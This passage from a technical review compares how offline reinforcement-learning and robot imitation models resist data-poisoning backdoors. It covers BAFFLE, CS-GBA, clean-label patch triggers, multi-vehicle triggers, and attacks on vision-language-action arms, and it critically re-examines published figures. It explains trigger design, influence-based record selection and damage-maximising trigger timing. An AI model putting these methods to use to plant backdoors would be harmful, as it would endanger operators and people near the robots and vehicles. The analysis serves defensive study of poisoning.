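| IQL | 80.2 | 59.4 | 63.5 | 9.1 | 53.0 |
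| BCQ | 57.8 | 52.1 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| BC | 86.4 | 41.3 | 76.2 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| BEAR | 62.2 | 78.9 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| TD3+BC | 85.5 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 32.3 | 61.9 |
| AWAC | 65.7 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 48.9 | 63.4 |
| PLAS-P | 82.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 | 64.2 | 65.3 |

Offline SAC ranks first only because it had little performance to lose. On HalfCheetah, the trigger lowered its return from −300 to −325, while CQL lost 2,990 points. The percentages measure how far the return fell towards that of the harmful policy, which was −374 on this task, so offline SAC's 25-point loss counts as 33.8 per cent.

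The percentage drop in score also means little for several of the driving results, because those policies could barely drive even without the trigger. AWAC, BEAR, PLAS-P and TD3+BC all earned less than 50 points without it, while BC, CQL and IQL earned at least 400.

Two of the published drops also don't match the returns listed beside them. BEAR's return on HalfCheetah fell from 4,100 to 1,773, which is a drop of 52.0 per cent by the paper's formula, but the paper reports 78.9 per cent. CQL's return on Hopper fell from 3,075 to 1,951, which gives 39.8 per cent instead of the reported 48.2. If the returns are right, the average drop becomes 54.3 per cent for BEAR and 47.4 per cent for CQL.

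Gong and colleagues describe BC as more vulnerable than the other learners, but four of the others have larger average drops in their table (three after correcting BEAR's figure). BC's results also vary widely by task. On HalfCheetah, it still earned 2,296 points under the trigger, more than any other learner except PLAS-P. On Walker2D, it earned only 835 points even without the trigger, about half of what CQL earned with the trigger.

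CQL has the smallest average drop among the learners that performed well, but its lead is modest. It lost more than BC, BCQ, TD3+BC and PLAS-P on HalfCheetah, and slightly more than BC on the driving task. IQL's advantage over BC comes entirely from the driving task, since both lost about 68 per cent on average across the three robot tasks.

The task often matters more than the learner. IQL lost 80.2 per cent on Hopper, where one bad movement can make the robot fall and end the episode, but only 9.1 per cent in the driving task. Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving task's trigger, a small white patch, makes a backdoor harder to implant. This can't be the whole explanation, because BCQ lost 54.4 per cent with the same patch.

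Averaging over 100 test episodes reduces random variation from testing but not from training. Gong and colleagues report training nine agents on each poisoned dataset, apparently one per learner, and don't say how many training seeds they used. Small differences in this table could therefore easily disappear or reverse in a second training run.

### Sustained and scattered triggers

Gong and colleagues also tested triggers that appeared for a single step at regular intervals. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a trigger at every fiftieth step is present for 20 steps in total, the same number as the sustained trigger. Scattered triggers reduced returns by an average of 28.3 per cent on Hopper, 12.9 per cent on HalfCheetah and 14.9 per cent on Walker2D, compared with 63.2, 53.9 and 64.7 per cent for the sustained one. On the driving task, the reductions were 20.1 per cent for scattered triggers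 and 47.4 per cent for a sustained one.

One likely reason is that a policy can recover more easily from a single bad action than from 20 in a row. In HalfCheetah, episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a bad stretch can't reduce the score by ending the episode early. BC normally earned about 4.2 points per step there. If it had earned as little as the harmful policy for 20 steps and then returned to normal, it would have lost about 90 points. It actually lost 1,878, so nearly all the damage came after the trigger had disappeared, perhaps because the robot was on its back.

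CQL stands out more when the trigger is brief. With a five-step trigger, CQL's return fell by an average of 5.6 per cent across the four tasks, compared with 37.3 per cent for BC. But we can't tell from returns alone whether CQL avoided the harmful actions or took them and recovered. A learner that produces a steadier walk could do well in this test even if it has learned the backdoor perfectly.

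### A second test of the same attack

*CS-GBA*, which introduces an attack that selects the records it poisons more carefully, also reran BAFFLE on CQL, IQL and BCQ in 2026, at the same poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The table shows the drop in the original test before the slash and the drop in the rerun after it. Each drop is a percentage of the raw return without the trigger, so the original figures differ slightly from those above.

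| Task and trigger | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 20 steps in a row | 64 / 3 | 64 / 2 | 56 / 2 |
| HalfCheetah, every tenth step | 35 / 37 | 37 / 27 | 43 / 22 |
| Walker2D, 20 steps in a row | 53 / 36 | 56 / 33 | 59 / 2 |
| Walker2D, every tenth step | 35 / 61 | 57 / 58 | 57 / 47 |

The rerun confirms that all three learners can acquire the backdoor, but it doesn't reproduce the damage from sustained triggers. On HalfCheetah, sustained triggers caused a drop of 2 or 3 per cent, roughly what would be expected if the robot wasted 20 of 1,000 steps and then recovered at once. Twenty scattered triggers caused larger drops there, of 5 to 9 per cent. The claim that sustained triggers are worse may therefore depend on training or testing details that differed between the two papers.

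CQL also loses its lead in the rerun. BCQ has the smallest drop in all four comparisons, and CQL has the largest when the trigger appears at every tenth step. The rerun's published results do not include the variation between training runs, so its ranking is no more certain than the original one.

On Hopper, the rerun used medium data instead of medium-expert data, and poisoning cut CQL's return without a trigger to 951, compared with about 2,000 for a policy trained on clean data. *CS-GBA* suggests that the ordinary values in BAFFLE's trigger make the network confuse normal states with triggered ones. A victim would probably notice such a poor policy, so this is closer to general sabotage than to a hidden backdoor. BCQ trained on the same data kept its normal performance without a trigger, and triggers at every tenth step reduced its return by only 5 per cent.

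### Why resistance to noise does not help

When Yang and colleagues randomly corrupted 30 per cent of the records, BC lost only 0.4 per cent of its average score. It lost 59.9 per cent under BAFFLE's trigger, although that attack altered only a third as many records. Random errors mostly cancel out, whereas BAFFLE's false actions all train the network towards the same harmful policy, and they occur only in states marked by a trigger that the network can recognise.

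In the earlier example, the correct torque is 0.5 but a tenth of the records contain −1. If those records also contain a trigger, a BC network that ignores it still outputs 0.35 everywhere, with a mean squared error of about 0.20. A network that outputs −1 in triggered states and 0.5 elsewhere has no error, so fitting the data well means learning the backdoor. Such a network doesn't output the harmful action in normal states, which is why the policy can still pass an ordinary test.

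Learning values doesn't solve this problem, because the data lack the correct action in triggered states. Every type of learner in the comparison should therefore be able to acquire a backdoor, but we can't infer from this which will suffer most. The results don't depend closely on the type of learner either. IQL and AWAC both use weighted imitation, but their average drops differ by about 10 points, and the drops for BCQ and PLAS-P, which both rely on generative networks, differ by about 9.

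If missing correct actions are the problem, adding them should weaken the backdoor. Wang and colleagues use this effect to hide a backdoor. Their attacker uploads poisoned episodes along with harmless ones that contain the same trigger, the correct actions and equally high rewards. The policy responds less to the trigger while both sets remain in the data, and a later request to delete the harmless set can restore the backdoor. The suppression isn't always complete. On Hopper, the trigger still reduced IQL's return by 26.0 per cent before the deletion.

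Learners also respond to states that resemble the trigger but don't match it. When Gong and colleagues added noise to BAFFLE's triggers, the average drop in performance barely changed, going from 31.0 to 30.4 per cent. Individual results varied more. On Walker2D, for example, IQL's drop shrank from 34.7 to 15.9 per cent.

### Other vehicles as triggers

A trigger can also be an event around the agent. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the movements of other vehicles as triggers in simulated driving. In one version, the backdoored policy suddenly turns left when two cars pass the victim's car at the same time, one on each side. The attacker can activate the backdoor by driving nearby, without interfering with the car's sensors.

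They tested five learners at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. BC-Safe is BC trained only on episodes with little recorded danger. COptiDICE represents learners that regularise their value estimates, and CDT is a Decision Transformer adapted for safety. The table shows the average return without and with the trigger, and the share of triggered episodes in which the car failed to reach its destination.

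| Learner | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 95 → 50 (90%) | 184 → 35 (71%) | 219 → 193 (31%) |
| BC-Safe | 97 → 51 (92%) | 189 → 36 (73%) | 203 → 54 (71%) |
| BCQ | 391 → 132 (69%) | 241 → 39 (83%) | 220 → 78 (78%) |
| COptiDICE | 368 → 8 (100%) | 310 → 43 (100%) | 265 → 51 (100%) |
| CDT | 292 → 145 (73%) | 217 → 141 (69%) | 225 → 145 (65%) |

COptiDICE was the best driver without the trigger on medium and hard roads, but with the trigger it never reached its destination. On hard roads, BC failed in 31 per cent of episodes with the trigger and 35 per cent without it. This apparent resistance is probably a quirk of one training run. BC-Safe is almost the same learner and gave nearly identical results on easy and medium roads, yet the trigger cut its return by 74 per cent on hard ones.

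BC also drove poorly even before poisoning. On easy roads, poisoning alone cut its normal return from 211 to 95, so the attack would have been easy to notice. BC-Safe's filter didn't help because the poisoned episodes recorded little danger and so passed through it.

CDT had the highest return under the trigger on easy and medium roads. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because its policy samples from a range of actions and so sometimes avoids the harmful one. If they are right, CDT has learned the backdoor but doesn't always act on it. It still failed to reach its destination in at least about two thirds of triggered episodes.

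Chen and colleagues tested only two of the same learners as Gong and colleagues, BC and BCQ, and the two studies rank them in opposite orders. BC's average drop was slightly larger than BCQ's in Gong and colleagues' tests, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it was 47 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for BCQ. Chen and colleagues averaged each result over 100 episodes but gave no error bars. Their paper also swaps some of COptiDICE's medium and hard results between tables.

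The study gives further evidence that correct actions in similar states limit a backdoor. At first, the poisoned COptiDICE policy also misbehaved when only one car passed, and on easy roads it failed in every such episode. These failures disappeared when Chen and colleagues added records of similar but harmless manoeuvres with the correct actions, but the policy still responded to the real trigger. This makes the backdoor harder to discover by accident, because two cars passing at once made up only 0.13 per cent of the passing events the researchers counted in a sample of real US traffic.

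More complicated triggers were harder to implant. When the trigger was one car braking ahead of the victim's car while another overtook it, COptiDICE failed in 56 per cent of triggered episodes on hard roads, compared with 100 per cent when the trigger was two cars passing together.

### Decision Transformers

Gong and colleagues did not test sequence models. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran BAFFLE on the Decision Transformer and two related models, using six D4RL tasks, three random seeds and three different target actions. They counted an attack as successful only if every number in the policy's action was close to the attacker's target at the triggered step.

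| Learner | Attack success rate | Share of clean return kept without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 43.0% | 71.9% |
| Decision ConvFormer | 38.1% | 84.4% |
| Graph Decision Transformer | 29.6% | 81.3% |

The attack was less reliable here and reduced normal performance more, which makes it easier to notice. Its success rate again varied widely by task. With the Decision Transformer, it was 94.6 per cent in a kitchen task but 16.6 per cent in AntMaze.

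These figures don't show that sequence models are safer than the nine learners Gong and colleagues compared. Gong and colleagues measured lost return, not the actions themselves, and an action that misses the attacker's exact target can still make a robot fall.

Using their own backdoor method, Dai and colleagues varied the reward attached to the target action and found that it made almost no difference to how often the trigger worked. This is consistent with BC's results under BAFFLE, where BC learns the backdoor even though it doesn't use the high rewards in the poisoned records.

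## How do learners that only imitate fare against triggers?

Behavioral cloning (BC) ranked fifth of the nine learners under BAFFLE's trigger. BC ignores rewards, so the high rewards BAFFLE wrote into the data had no effect on it. The attack still worked because BAFFLE also wrote in harmful actions, which BC learned to imitate. Kalra and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in BC even without false actions.

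Kalra and colleagues took their data from a car-racing game. The driver, a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, received images of 96 by 96 pixels and chose between accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. Kalra and colleagues added a red patch of three by three pixels to the corner of 5 per cent of the frames in which the driver accelerated. Since the driver accelerated in about 46 per cent of all frames, this altered 2.31 per cent of the dataset. They left every recorded action unchanged, which makes this a *clean-label* attack.

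| Patch | Average return without the patch | Frames on which the policy accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841.3 | 30.8% |
| Red | 839.0 | 96.5% with the patch |
| Fixed random noise | 836.6 | 80.4% with the patch |

The results are averages over ten seeds. The poisoned policies drive as well as the clean one, so a normal test would not expose them.

### Why correct actions don't help

In the poisoned dataset, the driver accelerates in every frame with a patch and in about 45 per cent of the other frames. The loss in behavioral cloning (BC) falls whenever the network uses a pattern that predicts the recorded action, and no feature of the road predicts acceleration as reliably as the patch.

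Suppose the network gives acceleration a probability of 0.6 on some stretch of road. If the driver accelerated there, the loss for that frame is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Using the patch to raise the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01. Every patched frame pushes the network to rely on the patch in this way, because the driver accelerates in all of them. Only patched frames of a bend where the driver turns could teach the network to ignore the patch, and the attacker has made sure there are none.

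The attacker has therefore created a false association without falsifying any actions, by choosing which frames receive the patch. Anyone who compares each image in the dataset with its action will find sensible driving throughout. The patch itself is the only evidence, and a red one is fairly easy to spot. Kalra and colleagues found that a patch of random noise, which is harder to notice, had to appear in 20 to 25 per cent of the acceleration frames, or 9 to 12 per cent of the dataset, for nearly complete control. Making the patch larger than about five by five pixels brought no further gain.

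Poisoning too many frames makes the attack noticeable because the car's normal performance drops. The normal return stayed roughly stable until 70 to 80 per cent of the acceleration frames had a patch, and it collapsed at 100 per cent. Kalra and colleagues suspect unstable training, but a simpler explanation is that the training data then contain no unpatched frames in which the driver accelerates, so the network does not learn to move off without a patch.

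A clean-label attack can only attach a trigger to an action the demonstrator took, so if an action appears in 1 per cent of the records, the attacker can poison at most that 1 per cent. Acceleration was an easy target because it was common in the data. With continuous torques, hardly any two records contain the same action, so the attacker would have to use records with roughly the right one. The figure of 2.31 per cent comes from one game with five actions, so it may be a poor guide to how much poison a robot's dataset would need.

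### When the trigger appears

To measure how much the moment of activation matters, Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker 100 activations and compared random timing with a more selective rule. Under this rule, the attacker reads the policy's action probabilities at every step and computes their *entropy*:

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of one action and highest when all five are equally likely. The attacker shows the trigger only if the entropy is below 0.005 and the preferred action is not acceleration. In such a state, the policy gives one action more than 99.9 per cent of the probability, which usually means only one action is acceptable, such as turning in a sharp bend.

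| Trigger | Never shown | 100 random steps | 100 critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 832.7 | 795.0 | −4,731.7 |
| Noise patch | 858.4 | 842.0 | 577.4 |

Random activations cost the policy less than 5 per cent of its return with either patch. At critical moments, the noise patch cost it a third, and the red patch made it fail completely. Once the car has left the track, the policy is in states that the demonstrations don't contain, so it goes on making mistakes after the trigger has gone. (The paper's discussion describes the critical states as uncertain ones, but its method selects the states in which the policy is most certain.)

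Some extremely bad runs must dominate the average of −4,731.7, so it is not a typical result. Its standard error over 100 runs is 1,178.6, which implies a standard deviation of almost 11,800. The selective attacker also needs continuous access to the policy's output, which somebody who sticks a red square on a road sign would not have. Even so, tests that trigger a backdoor at random times will underestimate the damage from an attacker who chooses the timing, which can be disastrous even when the tests show almost no harm.

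### Imitation with a desired return

The Decision Transformer imitates recorded actions too, but it also takes the desired return as an input. Xu and colleagues write its loss as the average over the data of

(1/K) · Σ ‖π(previous steps, Rₜ, sₜ) − aₜ‖²

where K is the number of steps in the model's memory, Rₜ is the return-to-go and aₜ is the recorded action. As in BC, the error being minimised is the distance from the recorded action. The rewards appear only on the input side.

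In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which altered 30 per cent of the records without a trigger, the Decision Transformer averaged 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption. Both scores are higher than IQL's 43.6 and 33.1, and roughly twice BC's. The means for each field over the three robots, calculated from the published scores, are very uneven:

| Altered field | Random | Adversarial |
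|---|---|---|
| State or next state | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Action | 20.7 | 13.4 |
| Reward | 60.9 | 56.8 |

States and next states share a row because the Decision Transformer reads whole episodes, which contain each state only once. Yang and colleagues therefore counted the same result twice in the overall average. This makes the Decision Transformer look better relative to IQL, which scores worst when next states are corrupted. Averaged over the other three fields, IQL leads by 52.0 to 44.2 under random corruption, and the two are nearly level under adversarial corruption, at 41.1 and 40.1. However, the Decision Transformer would not receive the false values if an attacker falsified only the separate next-state entries and the user built the episodes from the state entries.

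The Decision Transformer can use earlier states to make up for a false one. With a memory of 20 steps, it receives an average of about 14 genuine states at this corruption rate, along with the earlier actions. BC receives only the current state, so when that state is false, it learns to match a posture the robot never had with an action meant for the robot's real posture.

Memory helps less with false actions, because the model learns to reproduce the actions. A false action also remains in the input for later steps. Even random noise in the actions, which BC mostly averages out, hurts the Decision Transformer badly. It scores 20.7 to BC's 25.7, despite being far ahead of BC when any other field is corrupted. Xu and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the false actions. In the AntMaze tasks, the Decision Transformer scored 0 in all 16 corrupted tests, so its good results on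 the walking tasks do not carry over to mazes with rare rewards.

### Triggers in sequence models

With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, BAFFLE's average success rate across Dai and colleagues' three sequence models was 36.9 per cent. The rate was modest partly because of the target actions they chose. In separate tests of their own backdoor method, the attack succeeded in at least 99 per cent of attempts on all three walking and hopping robots when the target action set every torque to its upper or lower limit. When the target was zero torque, it succeeded in 77.7 per cent of attempts on HalfCheetah, 51.3 per cent on Hopper and 11.0 per cent on Walker2D. This is probably because the model's output cannot exceed the torque limits, so overshooting a limit still produces the target action, whereas a target of zero requires a precise output.

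The choice of trigger mattered just as much. On Walker2D, a trigger in the first three numbers of the state worked in 88.0 per cent of attempts, while one in the first, tenth and fourteenth numbers worked in 1.3 per cent. A low success rate for one trigger and one target is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Dai and colleagues' own attack, TrojanTO, alters a trained model instead of poisoning the dataset that the victim trains on. The attacker edits the model's weights using about 0.3 per cent of the episodes, then passes the model on. The attack's average success rate of 71.9 per cent shows what a dishonest supplier of trained models could do, so it can't be compared directly with BAFFLE's 36.9 per cent as a measure of robustness to bad data.

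In the same set-up, the reward attached to the target action hardly mattered. The poisoned records contain only the attacker's action for a triggered state, so asking for a high return cannot select a different one. Rewards did matter in the earlier one-state example, where false rewards made a Decision Transformer choose the worse action every time. That data contained two actions for the same state, and the desired return determined which one the model chose.

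The memory that protects these models from false states can also prolong a backdoor's effect. BC responds to a trigger only while the trigger is in view. Dai and colleagues trained Decision Transformers to continue with the target action for 5, 10 or 15 steps after a single triggered one, and the attack remained effective in all three cases. The effect ends when the triggered state drops out of the model's memory, which here holds about 20 steps. They again edited a trained model, so it is unclear how easily a poisoned dataset could have the same effect.

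### Robots trained on demonstrations

The largest imitation learners now in use are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers adapt them to a particular robot by training them on recorded demonstrations, usually without rewards. Poisoning rates in this field refer to whole demonstrations, not single records.

Very few poisoned demonstrations can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a small open model to pick up a toy brick with a real robot arm. To 320 clean episodes they added three poisoned ones, in which the instruction began with an invented trigger word and every action sent the arm to the same fixed pose. The trained robot never completed the task when the instruction contained the word, but still succeeded about 50 per cent of the time without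 it, the same rate as the clean model. The trigger also worked in the middle and at the end of the instruction, although the poisoned episodes had it only at the beginning.

A single poisoned episode reduced success under the trigger word to 6.7 per cent (6 of 90 runs). Poisoning caused only part of that drop, because the strange word alone lowered the clean model's success rate to 27.8 per cent (25 of 90). The arm made plausible movements towards the brick but failed to finish. It didn't go to the fixed pose, so one episode seems to have disturbed the model without teaching it the attacker's action. Bühler and Schutera trained one model at each poisoning level, on one task, and don't know whether three episodes would still be enough in a much larger dataset.

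Physical objects work as triggers too. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this on two commercial arms in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, using a smaller imitation policy that takes no instructions. They altered five episodes, 10 per cent of the data, so that the arm dropped a part while lifting it whenever an ordinary workshop object lay at the edge of the camera's view. The rest of each demonstration stayed intact. The trigger worked in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the arm and the task, and the policies completed 8 to 10 of 10 runs without it. Dropping a part breaks no limit on speed or force, so a conventional safety monitor would not stop the arm. The published results include no policy trained on clean data, so they do not show how often the object alone would have caused a failure.

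Attacks that need a long, precise sequence of actions are much less reliable. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in simulation with 4 per cent of the demonstrations poisoned. Backdoors meant only to make the robot fail succeeded in at least 98 per cent of triggered runs on average. Those meant to make it open its gripper succeeded in 74 to 97 per cent. When the robot had to carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker, the average success rate fell to 75, 52 and 48 per cent for the three models.

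At 1 per cent, the difference is larger. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two existing attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, on four models trained in the ordinary way on a mix of clean and poisoned demonstrations. The attacker's task was for the robot to put a trigger object on a plate instead of following its instruction. The table shows the share of triggered runs in which the robot failed its original task and, after the slash, the share in which it completed the attacker's task.

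| Model | Clean training | GoBA | BackdoorVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32.3% / 0% | 94.2% / 7.7% | 93.7% / 10.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.8% / 0% | 79.5% / 17.2% | 70.3% / 16.8% |
| π0 | 8.7% / 0% | 73.3% / 13.3% | 74.8% / 17.9% |
| π0.5 | 5.9% / 0% | 73.9% / 13.9% | 72.3% / 16.6% |

The poisoned robots nearly always moved towards the trigger object, so they had learned to respond to it, but many runs failed later. In one set of tasks, about half of all GoBA runs failed between lifting the object and releasing it, while 45 per cent of BackdoorVLA runs failed between the release and a stable placement. Imitation is fragile in normal tasks because errors accumulate, and this probably also works against the attacker, who has only a handful of demonstrations to teach the robot the whole sequence.

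Clean demonstrations also interfere with the poisoned ones, even though none of them contains the trigger, because both kinds change the same network weights. Huang and colleagues found that the updates from the two kinds pointed in opposing directions 68 per cent of the time. Their own attack avoids much of this conflict by training separate sets of weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations and merging them afterwards. Together with a trigger object designed for the model, this raised completion of the attacker's task to 78.2 per cent. An attacker who can only contribute data has no such control over training, so the low figures in the table better reflect that threat. Even in those results, the victim's robot abandons its task in most triggered runs.

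### What ignoring rewards gains and costs

BC ignores rewards, so it fully protects a user who trusts the recorded states and actions but not the rewards. Ignoring rewards gives very little protection against backdoors. The red-patch attack worked without false rewards, and the robot demonstrations had no rewards to falsify.

Learners that only imitate are at a disadvantage when the attacker can change every field except the rewards, for example because a separate system records them. A harmful action in a triggered state would then keep its true, low reward. In the earlier calculation for IQL, where the network's value for the triggered state stayed at its clean level, a poisoned record with zero reward had an imitation weight of 0.06. IQL would therefore treat 500 such records like 30 ordinary ones, while BC would copy all 500 at full weight. That calculation is a favourable case for IQL.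 If the attacker can also write a high reward, as in BAFFLE, the weighting helps the attack.

Genuine rewards would probably not help against a clean-label attack. The patched frames show a competent driver accelerating at sensible moments, so their rewards are good and a learner that estimates values has no basis for discounting those frames. Kalra and colleagues trained only BC on their patched data. They showed that BC is easy to backdoor, but IQL or CQL might have done no better.

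## How much worse is an attack that chooses its records carefully?

BAFFLE and the benchmark by Yang and colleagues both alter records picked at random. An attacker who can see the whole dataset can instead pick the most influential records, which can do much more damage. *CS-GBA* tested this with a backdoor in 5 per cent of the Walker2D records used to train CQL. When the trigger appeared at every tenth step, the policy earned 2,972 points if the poisoned records were random and 452 if they were chosen. But when the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, the two returns were 1,803 and 1,791, so choosing the records made almost no difference.

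### Why some records matter more than others

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measured a record's influence by how much the estimated value of a policy changes when the record is removed. In their simplest method, Q(s, a) is the average target, r + γQ(s′, a′), of all the records with similar states and actions. If there are N such records and one of them has the target y, removing it changes the average by

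(Q − y) / (N − 1)

The numerator of this fraction is the size of the record's *value error*, the gap between its target and the current estimate. The denominator depends on how many similar records there are. If ten similar records have an average target of 100 and one of them has a target of 10, removing that one raises the average by 10. The increase would be only 0.9 with 100 similar records, and 90 with two. The change then spreads to earlier states through their targets.

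To have much influence, a record also has to lie on a route that the policy would take. In a simulated navigation task, isolated records had a lot of influence if they led towards rewards and hardly any otherwise.

A single record can strongly affect results even in real data. Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of a treatment policy from 6,863 intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Removing one of those records would have changed the estimate by 29 per cent. That record contained one very low blood pressure reading, which a specialist judged to be either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. Once the researchers corrected the reading, the record no longer stood out.

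An attacker can exploit this kind of sensitivity. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used influence to design small changes to the data that caused large errors in a policy's estimated value. Such an attack could mislead a hospital that estimates a policy's value from recorded data because it cannot safely try the policy out.

A record's influence also depends on the method that uses the data. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three estimators to the same simulated cancer data, each had a different set of five most influential patient histories. An attacker who chooses records using one learner's value errors may therefore choose badly when attacking another.

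Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) derive a similar rule for neural networks in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Training reduces the squared value error, so each record changes the network in proportion to its error. All else being equal, a record with an error of 10 changes the network ten times as much as one with an error of 1. The rule is approximate because it leaves out the term that accounts for the other records, and calculating that term for a large network takes too much computation. Choosing records by value error therefore uses only the numerator of the fraction above.

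BC learns from records without computing value errors, so choosing records by value error should help an attack on BC only by accident. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor *CS-GBA* tested this.

### A backdoor in the records with the largest value errors

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy data poisoning attack method on offline reinforcement learning in unmanned systems*, were among the first to choose offline records by value error. They report that poisoning 1 per cent of the data, without a trigger, reduced performance by 84 per cent.

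*CS-GBA* applied careful record selection to backdoors in January 2026. Its attacker poisons the 5 per cent of records with the largest value errors. The trigger sets one number in the state to a high but ordinary value and leaves alone the numbers that normally change with it, so only the combination is unusual. The attacker keeps the harmful actions close to the recorded ones to try to stop pessimistic learners from rejecting them as unfamiliar.

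The table compares returns on Walker2D under BAFFLE, with 10 per cent of the records poisoned, and under *CS-GBA*, with 5 per cent. BAFFLE's result is before the slash.

| Trigger | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,402 / 3,430 | 1,227 / 1,429 | 2,052 / 2,035 |
| Every 10th step | 1,336 / 452 | 511 / 141 | 1,081 / 372 |
| Every 20th step | 3,234 / 3,166 | 896 / 877 | 1,344 / 1,078 |
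| Every 50th step | 3,345 / 3,176 | 1,064 / 1,061 | 1,969 / 1,518 |
| 20 steps in a row | 2,175 / 1,791 | 825 / 829 | 2,015 / 1,169 |

With a trigger at every tenth step, *CS-GBA* does far more damage to all three learners than the other attack, although it alters half as many records. With sparser triggers, the two attacks do nearly equal damage to CQL and IQL. The ranking of the learners under *CS-GBA* also changes with trigger spacing. With a trigger at every tenth step, BCQ loses 82 per cent of its normal return, CQL 87 and IQL 90. With one at every twentieth step, CQL loses 8 per cent, IQL 39 and BCQ 47.

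The difference is smaller on HalfCheetah, except for IQL. With a trigger at every tenth step, IQL's return falls to 2,395 under *CS-GBA* and 3,367 under BAFFLE, while CQL's is 2,873 under *CS-GBA* and 2,944 under BAFFLE. On Hopper, both attacks reduce CQL and IQL to below 40 points. *CS-GBA*'s main advantage there is that CQL still earns 1,941 points without the trigger, whereas under BAFFLE its return collapses even then.

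These comparisons change the trigger and the harmful actions as well as the choice of records. A separate test on CQL changed only which records were chosen. In the next table, the number before the slash is the return when the attack used a random 5 per cent of records.

| Trigger | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,485 / 3,430 | 4,796 / 4,726 | 1,989 / 1,941 |
| Every 10th step | 2,972 / 452 | 3,310 / 2,873 | 1,031 / 33 |
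| Every 20th step | 3,290 / 3,166 | 4,019 / 3,669 | 1,711 / 1,377 |
| 20 steps in a row | 1,803 / 1,791 | 4,691 / 4,371 | 1,486 / 1,256 |

The chosen records did more damage in every test with a trigger, but usually only slightly more. The two very large differences were both for robots that can fall over, with the trigger at every tenth step. Such a robot either recovers between triggers or falls and ends the episode, so a slightly stronger backdoor can turn a small loss into a total one. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, and this omission matters most near such a threshold.

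The trigger and the harmful action matter as well. With a BAFFLE-style trigger in the chosen records, CQL's return on Walker2D was 2,741 instead of 452, so the trigger made nearly as much difference as the choice of records. With a BAFFLE-style harmful action, the return was 994. On HalfCheetah, however, BAFFLE's actions did more damage than actions close to the recorded ones (2,281 compared with 2,873). These results only partly support the claim that pessimism suppresses unfamiliar harmful actions. In a triggered state, CQL's penalty favours the recorded harmful action, so pessimism may be less of an obstacle to a backdoor than *CS-GBA* assumes.

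The explanation based on value errors is also incomplete. The attacker overwrites the action, the reward and part of the state in each chosen record, so the record's new value error can be quite different from the one that led the attacker to choose it. The ranking by error still carries some information. With the next 5 per cent of records instead of the top 5 per cent, CQL's return at every tenth step was 1,580 on Walker2D. Across the three robots and six trigger patterns, the top 5 per cent did more damage in 13 of 18 comparisons.

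Poisoning more of the influential records made the attack easier to notice. With the top 10 per cent poisoned, CQL's normal return fell from 3,430 to 2,382 on Walker2D and from 1,941 to 937 on Hopper.

IQL's score of 141 on Walker2D is weak evidence about IQL, because it earned only 1,429 points without the trigger. Wang and colleagues' two tests have the same problem, since IQL's normal returns there were 1,712 and 1,438. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL earned about 3,600 points on medium Walker2D data with the true rewards. *CS-GBA* and Wang and colleagues both used the first version of this dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

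*CS-GBA* calls its attack black-box, meaning that the attacker doesn't control or observe the victim's training, but the attacker still needs the whole dataset and a value network trained on a clean copy of it. Anyone with the dataset could train such a network, so the label is reasonable if the network is separate from the victim's. The paper is unclear about this, since it describes the network both as a stand-in and as the victim's own. A contributor who uploads a few episodes to a shared collection could not carry out the attack, because most of the influential records would belong to other people.

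### Removing rare sequences

An attacker can also target records of behaviour that the dataset rarely covers. In driving data, for example, most records show a car going straight and only a few show it turning. If the attacker makes those few look like straight driving, the agent may never learn to turn.

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the coverage ratio used in the bound on IQL's losses from single state-action pairs to sequences. For a sequence τ of l steps, their coefficient is the largest value of

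d(τ) / μ(τ)

where d(τ) is the probability that the policy produces the sequence and μ(τ) is its probability in the data. The environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so the ratio reduces to the product of π(a | s)/μ(a | s) over the steps, where μ(a | s) is the behaviour policy's probability of the action. If the policy chooses each action twice as often as the behaviour policy did, the ratio is 2 for one step but 2⁵ = 32 for five.

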